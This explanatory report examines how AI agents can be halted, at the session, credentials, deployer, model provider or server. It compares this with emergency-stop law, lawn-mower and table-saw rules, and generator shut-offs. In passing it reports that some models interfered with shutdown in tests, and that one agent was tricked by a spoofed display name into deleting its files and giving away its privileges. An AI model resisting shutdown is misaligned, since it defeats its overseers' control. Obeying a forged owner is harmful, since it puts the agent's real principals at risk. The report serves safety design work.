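# Voluntary and Mandated Shutdown Features in AI Agent Products

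## What it means to stop an AI agent, and who can require it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as an email account, a database or a web browser, with little human involvement. An agent can send an order or delete a file itself, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice. The ability to halt an agent is therefore a safety feature, like the emergency stop on a lathe. A stop control is any feature that lets a person or an automatic monitor halt a running product. Some firms build stop controls without being legally required to, and some legislatures have started to require them. How well either approach works depends on what the control halts, which is less obvious for an agent than for a lathe.

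The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses four criteria for the thirty products it documents. The system has to do most of a task without continuous input, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) emphasizes direct access to tools because it turns a system's output into action.

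### Why closing the window may not be enough

Many agents run outside the window where the user set them up. A ChatGPT user can create a task that starts at a fixed time or whenever a Gmail account receives a new message. Tasks that respond to events can run up to thirty times an hour. According to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the user pauses or deletes tasks on a separate page called Scheduled. Archiving or deleting a task's chat also pauses the task, but OpenAI does not list closing the browser as a way to pause it.

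Staufer and colleagues found six business products whose agents, once deployed, can start on an event such as a new email and finish with no human involved. Another program can also start an agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes a service that queues such a run without returning an ID for it, so the caller has no ID to use in a request to cancel it.

### One ordering agent, five places to halt it

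Suppose a furniture maker sets up an agent that uses a company mailbox to order materials. The agent checks stock at six each morning, answers suppliers' emails, and hands price comparisons to a second agent (a sub-agent). The furniture maker is the deployer, the firm that uses the AI system. The provider is the firm that built the system and put it on the market. One morning the agent starts ordering ten times the usual number of hinges.

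The purchasing clerk, who has the session open, can press stop, but at best that ends only the run on the screen. Tomorrow's six o'clock run is still scheduled, the sub-agent may still be working, and the suppliers already have the orders that were sent. Even the current run may not stop properly. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six open-source frameworks, which developers use to build agents. In all five frameworks that can pause for human approval, pausing one action did not hold back another that the agent had launched in the same step, so an email could be sent while the person was still deciding. Some cancelled runs also completed an action after being reported as stopped. Khan first used scripted workflows with no AI model, to isolate the frameworks' own behaviour. With live models in charge, an action went ahead when it should have been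 blocked in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more everyday benchmark tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the flaw did not show. For the clerk, a safe state would mean that the run has ended, no order is half placed, and there is a list of what was sent.

The next place to stop an agent is at its credentials, the digital keys that open the mailbox and other tools, which the company's IT administrator controls. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to disable a single agent's identity so that it receives no new access tokens (short-lived passes to a service). However, *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens (CM0077)* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that nobody can revoke a Microsoft 365 access token that has already been issued. These tokens expire after an hour by default, so an agent with a fresh one could, in principle, go on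 ordering hinges for most of that hour. Some applications also issue their own session tokens, which, according to Microsoft's guidance on revoking access, the application has to revoke because Microsoft's identity service cannot do so directly. Disabling the identity also leaves the agent's program running, and it may retry or switch to another route, such as a supplier's web form. The agent is in a safe state only when the mailbox refuses its messages, unsent orders stay unsent, and no other account lets it buy things.

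If the administrator cannot tell which agent is at fault, the deployer can halt its whole installation. Microsoft offers policies that block every agent identity in a company's account from signing in. Other agents then begin to fail, sometimes silently, and users complain to the helpdesk. The policies would also miss some older agents, which run under ordinary application identities. In OpenAI's product, administrators can unpublish or delete agents, according to the company's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). A safe state is harder to reach when the whole installation is halted, because the halt also stops agents that were working properly. If one of them was halfway through paying invoices, somebody has to find out which invoices it paid and pay the rest.

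The provider of the underlying model can refuse to answer the agent's requests. This stops new instructions, but as Perez points out, the program that drives the agent keeps running and may still carry out instructions it has already received. The program might also soon be connected to another model, since nine of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined let the customer choose among models from different providers. The provider also knows little about what a sudden halt would do in the furniture maker's warehouse. For the agent to stop safely, the program has to respond to the loss of its model by reporting unfinished work and closing down, rather than trying to work around the loss.

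The last party is the cloud operator, which can shut down the server on which the program runs. This is often a different firm from the one that hosts the model, so the model stays available to its other users. The program can start again on another server. Cutting the power is cruder still, since it can corrupt the logs of what the agent did. A safe state here requires intact logs and no automatic restart. Perez divides the technical options more finely, into six places where an agent can be halted, from the model down to the processors and the electricity supply, and observes that halting it at any of them does not undo effects it has already produced elsewhere. After any such halt, someone at the furniture maker still has to call the suppliers about the hinges.

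### When a stop is complete

Broadly, a safe state is the condition a system must be in after a stop so that the stop itself does no harm. Chemical plant engineers have long had to plan for this, because an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process controls. With an AI agent, the difficulty is knowing whether its work has ended at all.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an agent's work can continue even when every signal indicates that it has stopped. The agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then successfully cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit, but a remote worker still picks up the message and completes the reservation. Deleting the remote worker doesn't solve the problem if another department also has a valid claim on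 it. In the furniture maker's case, the sub-agent that compares prices might also serve the sales team.

Their remedy has two parts. The operator retires the authorization the agent was working under, and each outside service then installs a "fence", a check that refuses any new action that depends on the retired authorization. In their tests, an action already on the schedule still went through after cancelling alone, and after retiring the authorization without a fence. The service refused the action when both parts were in place. The method returns one of three verdicts: stopped, not stopped, or indeterminate. Silence from a service counts as indeterminate, however long the operator waits. That seems the right default, but it means that a supplier's ordering system with no way to check or block pending work can never contribute to a verdict of "stopped", and the furniture maker cannot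 redesign that system.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that overseers should be able to track every sub-process an agent has handed to others, and to restart the work safely if the interruption was a mistake. Operators will presumably be quicker to stop an agent if they can easily undo a false alarm.

The same work treats containment as a separate measure. Containment means setting limits in advance on what an agent can reach, such as an isolated computing environment or narrow permissions. OpenAI, for example, lets the person who builds a workspace agent restrict its outgoing email to recipients at a particular domain. A similar rule could limit the ordering agent to an approved supplier, and it would apply before anyone noticed a problem. It would not end a run, however, so the agent could keep ordering hinges from that supplier.

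Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so a stop should work through credentials, permissions and servers that the agent cannot alter.

### Capacity and authority

The person who is able to stop an agent is often not the person entitled to stop it. The purchasing clerk has a stop button but perhaps no right to halt orders for the whole factory, while the production manager has that right but no login. Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides this problem because it implies that only the engineering needs to be settled. Perez breaks the matter into four questions.

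Perez's technical affordances are what someone can stop, at which site, how fast, and with what side effects. The walk through the furniture maker's systems described these. Interruption authority concerns who may stop the system, under what conditions, and over whose objection. An "epistemic trigger" is the evidence that justifies a stop, such as one odd order or a week of them. "Epistemic standing" concerns whose knowledge counts. A supplier who receives an absurd order may be the first to see that something is wrong, but has no access to the agent and possibly no one to call.

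Other industries have faced the same questions. Perez recounts that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. Spreading authority widely carries a risk with AI agents, because a command to stop can be forged. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

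### How a stop control gets into a product

The simplest route is for firms to add controls voluntarily. OpenAI set its workspace agents to ask for approval before they change anything in a connected app, unless the builder alters the setting. But firms may still build too few controls, because part of the harm falls on others. A supplier who cut timber for a mistaken order is not the provider's customer and has no say in the design. Buyers also cannot easily judge quality. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in, and an unreliable stop button of the kind Khan measured looks just like a reliable one until somebody needs it. Stopping an agent also interrupts a service that someone is paying for. OpenAI says workspace agents use credits when they run, so a halted agent uses none. However, cautious corporate buyers may prefer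 a product they can switch off, which gives firms an incentive to provide that option. The strength of this incentive will vary by market.

Firms can also make joint commitments. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, AI developers pledged to delay or withhold models under certain conditions. The pledge covers whether to develop or release a model, but it does not specify how to halt an agent already at work in a customer's mailbox.

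A technical standard is a published specification of what a feature must do and how to test it. It is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. Existing AI documents are looser than this definition. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 offers guidance on rollback plans and on turning features off, which Perez counts as non-binding. Governments also publish guidance. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), introduced recommended measures for organisations that deploy agents.

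Customers can insist on a stop control in a contract. The furniture maker might refuse to buy unless the provider guarantees a halt within a minute and a list of unfinished work. A large buyer could probably get such a clause, but a small one would more likely have to accept the standard terms.

Liability gives firms a reason to prevent harm because they expect to pay for it, and an insurer can strengthen that incentive by making cover depend on a working stop. The incentive helps only if the firm that pays could have built the stop. Perez, drawing on earlier research into human oversight, warns that blame can instead fall on the employee overseeing the system, who had little control over it.

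The remaining route is a mandate, which is a legal duty to include the feature, backed by a penalty or a bar on sale. Perez found binding stop requirements of some kind in seven of forty AI governance instruments. A mandate can set the goal and leave the details to a technical standard. Much of the law's practical force then depends on how well engineers wrote the standard.

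## The emergency stop on industrial machines

Factory machinery is the longest-running example of a legal duty that relies on engineers' standards for its detail. As of December 2026, the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) still governs new machines in the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) will replace it on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French body that tracks workplace risks, confirms that the July amendments to EU digital law did not change that date.

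### From legal goal to finished machine

The law sets goals, called essential health and safety requirements. Under the Regulation, a machine must have one or more emergency stop devices that people can see, recognise and reach quickly. Each must stop the hazardous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. Hand-held machines are exempt, as are machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The text does not specify the button's colour or a stopping time in seconds.

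Engineers supply that detail through standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write standards for the legal requirements. *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) contains the request for the new Regulation. A standard that these bodies adopt at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. The Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a machine that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity. A maker may choose a different design but must then show, without this presumption, that the design meets the legal goal. If the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable, the Commission can write its own "common specifications".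 The AI Act relies on harmonised standards in the same way.

The maker then assesses the risks, builds the machine, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, all before sale. For most machines, no outsider checks this work first. Makers of certain listed products that are more dangerous, including many woodworking saws and metal presses, may do their own assessment only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need an independent assessor, known as a notified body, so they have a practical reason to follow standards that are formally voluntary. A few products, including safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning, always need an outside assessor. National authorities can later order a repair, a withdrawal or a recall, and each member state sets its own penalties.

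Standards can arrive later than the law that depends on them. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the EU's machinery expert group show that the first decision citing standards under the new Regulation had not yet been issued in April 2026, though the Commission called it a priority. The existing list, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023), supports the old Directive. EUROGIP noted that in August there were still no harmonised standards under the Regulation for AI in machines, so makers may use those cited under the AI Act in the meantime. The Commission has since proposed to speed up standard-setting generally, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Until the standards arrive, makers must still comply with the law but have no agreed way to prove that they do.

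### What counts as an emergency stop

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger a machine's emergency stop, which rules out a password or a second, confirming press. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it may not interfere with other protection such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person.

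Once someone presses the button, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and start commands have no effect on the halted operations. The reset itself must not start the machine. If a colleague twists the button free while a maintenance worker has an arm inside, nothing should move until someone separately presses start. On a production line, each button stops a defined section of machinery. The Regulation also requires that stop controls be able to halt connected equipment if its continued running could be dangerous. The furniture maker's ordering agent had this problem with its sub-agent, which could keep working after the clerk pressed stop.

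ISO also requires emergency stops to be designed so that the person deciding whether to press one need not consider the effects. The designer considers them in advance, for instance by choosing how sharply the machine brakes or in what order its parts shut down. People may still not press the stop. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed a marked stop button without using it, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button needlessly can also do harm, since an escalator that halts abruptly can injure riders.

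An emergency stop helps only after someone has noticed the danger and reached the button, and by then a hand may already be in the press. The standard therefore forbids makers from using it as a substitute for guards and other safeguards.

### Choosing how to stop a loaded robot

A separate standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three ways to stop. *Stop Categories*, from a manual by the robot maker Universal Robots, describes them for a robot arm. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the arm to an orderly halt and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to an orderly halt but leaves the power on. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* page says that only Categories 0 and 1 are suitable for a shutdown when there is danger. Within those limits, according to the equipment supplier Schneider Electric, the machine's maker chooses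 based on the risk assessment and what the machine has to do.

Suppose a robot uses an electromagnet to carry a 40-kilogram casting 1.5 metres above the floor, moving sideways at 1.5 metres per second, and a worker steps into its path. If a Category 0 stop cuts power to everything, including the magnet, the casting drops. Its sideways motion carries 45 joules of energy (half its mass times its speed squared). A fall to the floor would release about 590 joules (its mass times gravity times the height), thirteen times as much. Leaving aside the weight of the arm, the stop could do more harm than the movement it ended.

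Under the Regulation, a machine may not drop or throw a piece it is holding, even if the power fails. Some circuits may therefore stay live to hold parts, and ISO mentions magnetic chucks as equipment that may have to keep running during an emergency stop. The designer could give the magnet its own power supply, or use a gripper that springs shut when it loses power.

With the grip secured, Category 1 probably suits this robot best. If the motors brake the arm evenly over half a second, it travels just under 40 centimetres before the power goes off and mechanical brakes hold it. The designer has to place the guard or the sensor that detects people far enough away to allow for that distance. But if the fault is in the controller that manages braking, a Category 1 stop depends on the failed component, so cutting the motors' power at once is safer. Category 2 would do if the arm only has to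 wait for the next casting. The motors stay live during a Category 2 stop, so the Regulation requires the machine to monitor and maintain the standstill.

Stopping an AI agent halfway through paying invoices involves a similar choice. Letting it finish the current payment first is tidier, but relies on the agent still behaving predictably.

### Why workers defeat safeguards

A machine that met every requirement when it was sold may no longer do so a year later, because its users can disable or bypass its safety features. The best-known evidence is *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study of German metalworking firms by HVBG, a federation of accident insurers that later became part of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). The insurers covered about 133,000 firms in metalworking alone, so they used two surveys instead of inspecting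 every workplace.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports a survey of 940 people on how common it was to defeat these devices. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other staff and managers attending training courses. On average, they estimated that nearly 37% of protective devices were out of action, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are averages of opinions, not counts of machines. Safety specialists employed by the firms themselves gave a lower overall estimate of just under a third.

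In the other survey, inspectors documented 202 cases of defeated safeguards that they found on routine visits or were shown by staff. The sample included no intact machines, so it can't be used to estimate how common defeat is, and obvious tampering was easier to find than changes to software. The survey is much better evidence of how and why people defeat safeguards. Typically someone had bridged or removed the switch that detects an open guard, or had pushed a loose actuator into it so that the guard appeared closed. This took about twelve minutes on average, and about three-quarters of cases needed no special tool or key. 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so age was not the explanation, and about half carried the CE mark.

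When inspectors asked operators what they gained by defeating the protection, about a quarter mentioned faster work and higher output. Others wanted a better view of the workpiece, quicker fault-finding or quicker setting up. In more than 9% of cases the work could not be done otherwise. Of the machines whose protection people had defeated for automatic running or for setting up, some 30 to 40% offered no safe way to do that task with the protection working. That is a failure of design, which more operator training would not have fixed. When people had disabled a device for one particular task, they left it disabled for automatic running too in more than two-thirds of cases.

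Operators also rated the added hazard lower than inspectors did, averaging 2.5 against 4.2 on a six-point scale. The machines examined had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though not necessarily because of the tampering. Employers tolerated the tampering in almost 60% of cases and expected it in about 14%. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the device, and in 10 the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a key or a code.

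These findings are mostly about guards and the switches attached to them, so they do not show how often people disable emergency stop buttons. Operators have more reason to disable an interlocked guard, which gets in the way every time they want to reach the workpiece, than a button that does not affect their work until they press it. Many American drivers rejected the seat-belt interlock for much the same reason. In an AI agent, a request for approval before each action resembles the guard more than the button, so I expect users to switch it off more readily than a stop control they rarely touch.

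The insurers' research institute, IFA, surveyed tampering again between the end of 2019 and the summer of 2022. This time DGUV recruited 839 participants from all industries through trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that they judged more than a quarter of all machines to have been tampered with, and gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from the practice. The result is not comparable with the earlier 37%, because that was a share of protective devices in metalworking and because the later participants chose to take part. The new survey also found a statistically significant link between managers' tolerance of frequent tampering and accidents.

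### What designers and regulators changed

EU law already required guards that were "not easy to by-pass" before the German study, so part of the problem was how to define "easy". The European standard for interlocks counted a bypass as easy if someone could do it by hand or with a readily available object, such as a coin, a key or a piece of sheet metal. According to the DGUV report, a 2005 draft amendment added spare actuators and common tools, such as screwdrivers and pliers, to the list. ISO 14119, which replaced that standard in 2013, also tells designers to reduce the motive for bypassing interlocks.

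The German approach has since centred on why users bypass protection. IFA publishes a matrix for rating how much incentive a machine gives its users to do so, and DGUV recommends it to both makers and operators. Mining Report's *Playing Dangerously with Fire* describes a working group that the insurers set up in 2008 to develop design examples and other aids. It adds that a machine with a high incentive for tampering counts as unsafe and that firms must not operate it. This moves some of the blame from the worker who bridged the switch to the people who designed and bought the machine.

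The Regulation, like the Directive before it, also allows operators to work with a guard open if they select a special mode. This mode disables all the others and lets hazardous parts move only under reduced-risk conditions and while the operator holds down a control. An operator who can set up a machine this way has less reason to bypass the guard's safety switch. The Regulation also requires machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their software, whether legitimate or not.

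Nobody has used the same method to measure tampering with safeguards before and after these changes, so their effect is unknown. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) still reports tampering on both newer and older machines.

### Maker's duty and employer's duty

The United States places the main duty on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to guard dangerous machine parts, whoever built the machine. OSHA does not approve machines before sale, and builders of ordinary industrial machines make no federal declaration of conformity. Many builders follow voluntary standards anyway, because customers ask for them and injured workers can sue.

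Requiring makers to fit an emergency stop puts one on each new machine, including those bought by small workshops with no safety expertise. It does little about a supervisor who tolerates a bypassed switch. OSHA can penalise the supervisor's firm, but only if an inspector finds the switch or someone reports it, and an employer who buys a poorly guarded machine has to pay to fix it. European countries combine duties on makers with duties on employers. The Regulation lets them set their own rules to protect workers who use machines, and DGUV notes that in Germany both makers and operators must prevent incentives to bypass safeguards.

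An AI agent's provider is in the machine maker's position, and its deployer is in the employer's. However, a machine maker seldom learns that a customer has bypassed a switch, while a provider that hosts an agent on its own servers could often see that a customer has turned off the approval step.

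## Automatic shut-off on mowers, table saws and generators

Lawn mowers, table saws and portable generators can be built to shut off without anyone pressing an emergency stop. The mower's blade stops when the user lets go of the handle, the saw's blade stops when it touches skin, and the generator's engine stops when carbon monoxide builds up around it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) made the automatic stop compulsory on mowers, dropped a proposed rule for table saws in 2025, and proposed a rule for generators in 2016 and again in 2023 without completing it.

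### The test for leaving a hazard to industry

The CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing a mandate if compliance with that standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and firms are likely to comply substantially. Under the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title, if makers offer a standard that meets both conditions while the agency is writing a rule, the agency must end its rulemaking. The organisation that developed the standard must have given it final approval, but the standard need not have taken effect.

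Where an industry has already adopted a voluntary standard, the agency can issue a rule only if it finds that the standard fails one part of the test, that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. The law gives no percentage for "adequately" or "substantial". Effectiveness and compliance both matter, because a standard that would prevent 95% of injuries if every product followed it prevents fewer than 10% if only a tenth do. The statute, as compiled in CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act*, also requires the agency to monitor compliance with any voluntary standard on which it relies.

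These conditions give an industry several ways to resist a rule. ISHN's *Industries turn to Bracewell lobbyists to scuttle product safety rules* describes them as constraints that make it "not so hard to tie the agency in knots". Congress added the duty to defer to voluntary standards in 1981, two years after the CPSC issued its mower rule, so the agency never had to show that the mower makers' own standard failed this test. It did have to persuade a court that the rule was reasonably necessary.

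### Three seconds to stop a mower blade

In the late 1970s, the blades of walk-behind mowers injured about 77,000 Americans a year, including about 9,900 who lost at least one finger or toe. Shields can keep a user's foot away from the blade while the user is pushing the mower, but they do less to protect someone who leaves the handle and reaches under the running mower to clear grass.

The CPSC requires rotary mowers to have a control on the handle that the user must hold to keep the blade turning. The blade must stop within three seconds after the user lets go. A second control prevents the user from restarting it by accident. The rule, 16 CFR 1205, also requires shielding and a warning label. Its blade requirements apply to rotary mowers made after 30 June 1982, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015).

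The three-second limit came mainly from studies of how quickly people reach the blade after letting go. In a test by the CPSC's medical staff, five people took an average of 2.8 seconds when moving casually and 1.8 seconds when hurrying. A study of 100 people recorded times from 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so some people would still reach a moving blade under the three-second limit. A faster brake would have protected more of them but cost more. The industry had suggested allowing seven seconds.

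Mower makers challenged the rule in court, as did a consumer advocate who wanted a limit of two seconds or less. Writing for a federal appeals court, Judge Gee (1980) upheld most of the rule in *Southland Mower Company et al., Petitioners, v. Consumer Product Safety Commission, Respondent*. The makers argued that because few mechanisms could meet the three-second limit, it was in effect a design requirement, which the law discouraged. The court disagreed, since makers could stop the engine, use a brake-clutch that disconnects and brakes the blade while the engine keeps running, or invent something else.

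The makers also said that brake-clutches were unreliable. One company had tested 19 mowers with five clutch designs, and none lasted the full 250 hours. The clutch supplier replied that the engines in that test ran too slowly for its product. In a separate trial, a federal purchasing agency used 50 brake-clutch mowers in ten places for four months without a brake-clutch failure. The court gave most weight to the fact that at least two manufacturers were already selling mowers that met the limit.

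The court did side with the makers on one point and struck out the CPSC's test of whether a foot could reach the blade through the chute that throws out the grass. Only one of the 36 foot injuries in a study had happened that way, and the court held that a single accident could not establish an unreasonable risk.

### What the stop cost, and who would pay

In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Findings* (2013), the agency estimated that the whole rule would add about $35 to the price of an average mower, including $31 for the blade stop. The increase ranged from 7% for some self-propelled models to 30% for hand-started petrol push mowers. Over a mower's expected eight-year life, $35 comes to about $4.40 a year.

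Americans had about 40 million mowers in use, and each had roughly a one in 520 chance of causing a blade injury in a given year. An injury cost about $3,300 on average, excluding pain and suffering, so the expected cost was $6.35 per mower per year. The CPSC expected the rule to eliminate 83% of that cost, or $5.30, for a net benefit to the buyer of 90 cents a year.

The makers attacked this narrow margin by pointing out that only an eighth of mowers would be new after one year, so the average injury cost across all mowers would fall by just 70 cents, against the $4.40 that buyers paid. Gee rejected this argument because the 70 cents was averaged over all mowers, while the people who paid the $4.40 had new mowers and received the full protection from the first day. Counting pain and suffering would also have widened the margin considerably.

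The CPSC expected people to disable a control that made them restart the mower with a pull cord every time they let go, so it allowed engine-stopping designs only with a powered restart. German insurers later took the same approach to machine guards. Mower makers argued that consumers who removed a safety device had chosen the risk. Gee held that the agency could consider foreseeable misuse, particularly because no evidence showed that mower users understood the danger.

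Congress then overrode the CPSC on restarting. A law of August 1981 required the agency to accept mowers that stop the engine and need a manual restart, provided the starter is within 24 inches of the top of the handle or a shield surrounds the whole mower. This spared makers the cost of a clutch or an electric starter, but it brought back the nuisance of restarting by hand, which the agency had tried to eliminate. An owner tired of pulling the cord can tie the control down with string.

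### Did mower injuries fall?

CPSC's *Lawn Mower Safety* gives a figure of 37,000 hospital-treated injuries from walk-behind mowers in 1986, and a later CPSC fact sheet gives about 35,000 emergency-room cases a year for 2013 to 2015. Both are less than half the late-1970s figure of 77,000, which covers only blade injuries. Because the later figures cover all walk-behind mower injuries, which can include burns and injuries from thrown stones, blade injuries could have fallen even further.

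However, the timing of the decline does not fit the rule well. At the sales rate of the late 1970s, only about half the mowers in use in 1986 would have been new enough to be covered by the rule. If the rule prevented 77% of blade injuries, as the CPSC had forecast, the injury total should have dropped to around 47,000 by then, and to well below 37,000 once the older mowers were out of use. The total seems to have fallen faster than that at first and then barely changed for almost thirty years. Changes in how the agency counted injuries, in the number of people mowing, or in the share using riding mowers could all have contributed. Figures from before the rule are not consistent either. CPSC (1974) reported 60,500 emergency-room injuries in a year, but that count included garden tractors.

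*Labeling and performance standards for product safety* (1996), an economic study of the mower rule, found that the blade stop reduced injuries but the warning label had no measurable effect. It also estimated that the regulatory process took about nine years, even though two firms were already selling mowers with the blade stop before the rule took effect.

### A saw that can detect a finger

Automatic shut-off is harder to engineer for table saws. The user's hands are close to the blade during normal work, so a control that stops the blade when the user lets go is of little use. The saw has to stop the blade after it touches the hand but before it cuts deeply.

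In 1999 the inventor Stephen Gass developed SawStop, a system that stops a table saw's blade when it touches skin. It puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Skin draws off some of that signal because the human body conducts electricity and stores charge, whereas dry wood has little effect. When the electronics detect the change, they release a spring that drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within a few milliseconds, and its momentum pulls it down below the table. The user usually gets only a nick, but the blade is ruined and the brake cartridge is spent. Very wet wood can also set off the brake, so the saw has a bypass mode, which a user may leave on.

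In the test the CPSC eventually proposed, a probe standing in for a finger moves towards the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the cut may be no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. At that speed the saw has 3.5 milliseconds after first contact to stop the blade, unless it moves the blade out of the way. A blade turning 4,000 times a minute completes less than a quarter of a revolution in that time.

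Gass first tried to license the invention to the established saw makers. It received admiring reviews and awards, but several years of effort "came to naught", according to *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*. Gass and his colleagues then founded their own company, also called SawStop, and began making saws in 2004. They had already petitioned the CPSC in 2003 to require all table saws to limit injury from contact with the blade.

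A maker had reason to hesitate because the feature made each saw more expensive, while most of the cost of a lost finger fell on the user, the user's employer or an insurer. Introducing it might also make it harder for the firm to defend older models in court.

### The Osorio verdict

One of these firms was eventually found liable. Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer, badly injured his hand in 2005 on a Ryobi saw without contact detection. He sued its maker, One World Technologies, arguing that the design was defective because a safer one existed. The company replied that the technology would have made a light, inexpensive saw much heavier and more expensive. In 2010 a federal jury in Massachusetts awarded Osorio $1.5 million. An appeals court upheld the verdict the next year, holding that the jury was entitled to weigh cost against safety.

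The verdict did not lead the industry to adopt contact detection. If a maker sold 100,000 saws, $1.5 million would come to $15 a saw, far less than the feature would have added to the price. Many injured users never sue, and a jury elsewhere might side with the maker.

### Twenty-two years without a table-saw rule

The Commission voted in 2006 to grant the 2003 petition, then lost the quorum it needed to act. It opened a rulemaking in October 2011, published a proposed rule in May 2017 and revised the proposal in November 2023.

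The agency estimated in 2017 that the rule would bring a net benefit of between $625 million and $2.3 billion a year. Miller and Yarborough explain in *CPSC Table Saw Proposal* that the agency calculated what blade injuries cost society and counted the expected reduction as the benefit. According to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*, the National Consumers League, which supports a rule, puts these injuries at 54,850 a year, including 4,000 amputations, at a cost of more than $4 billion. That is over $70,000 per injury. The mower calculation used $3,300, in 1970s dollars and with no value for pain. The table-saw estimate included pain and suffering, which is hard to price, so its result depends much more on how pain is valued.

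The Power Tool Institute, the saw makers' trade association, replied in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that the rule would more than double prices and that voluntary standards were enough. Those standards already required better guards and a riving knife, a fin behind the blade that helps keep the wood from being thrown back at the user. Neither helps much if the user has taken the guard off. A 2017 CPSC analysis had found no clear drop in injuries after the improved guards were introduced.

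The price objection is stronger for cheap saws than for expensive ones. Adding a few hundred dollars to the price of a cabinetmaker's machine may hardly affect sales, but it could make a basic portable saw too expensive for a home user. Some people would then keep an old saw or cut the wood with a different tool, and the rule would not protect them.

Patents were a more unusual obstacle. Miller and Yarborough noted that only SawStop and Bosch had saws that could meet the proposed test, that SawStop held more than 100 related patents, and that it was suing to stop Bosch's sales. In 2017 a US trade tribunal barred imports of Bosch's saw. Like the mower rule, the proposed rule specified a result and left the means open, but other makers might have had to pay SawStop, which had asked for the mandate and stood to profit from it, or leave the market.

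In 2024, SawStop offered to give the public one important patent if the rule took effect. The Power Tool Institute objected that SawStop had consistently declined to license its other patents and had not committed to licensing them on fair terms. It added that in May 2024 SawStop had sued Felder, a maker whose saw the CPSC had cited as an alternative. The institute also argued that some of the patents could cover almost any device that reacted fast enough. The industry was partly responsible for its own position because it had turned down a licence twenty years earlier, but the patents were still a problem for the agency.

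In August 2025, under new leadership, the CPSC announced that it would drop its table saw proposal along with several others. Acting Chairman Peter Feldman said that the agency would not spend its resources on rules that reduce consumer choice or "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". The decision came during a legal fight over the removal of commissioners, according to *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*, an account by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Consumer advocates quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* warned of more amputations.

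The Commission formally withdrew the proposed rule on 29 September 2025. Its notice (Federal Register, 2025) states only that it no longer intends to issue a final rule and that any later attempt would need a new proposal. The notice contains no finding that a voluntary standard would adequately reduce injuries. As of late 2026, contact detection therefore remains a voluntary feature that buyers have to pay for if they want it.

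### Two standards for stopping a generator

Portable generators give off carbon monoxide, a colourless, odourless gas that can kill people who never touch the machine. The danger is greatest when someone runs a generator in a basement or garage during a power cut. Carbon monoxide from portable generators kills about 70 people a year in the United States.

The CPSC's first proposal, in 2016, would have limited how much carbon monoxide a generator could emit per hour but did not require a shut-off. In 2018, the Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) and the safety organisation UL each published a voluntary standard with a shut-off requirement, ANSI/PGMA G300 and UL 2201 respectively.

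| | ANSI/PGMA G300 | UL 2201 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine stops at a peak reading of | 800 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Engine stops at a ten-minute average of | 400 parts per million | 150 parts per million |
| Limit on emissions | none | 150 grams an hour |
| Share of modelled deaths prevented | about 87% | nearly 100% |

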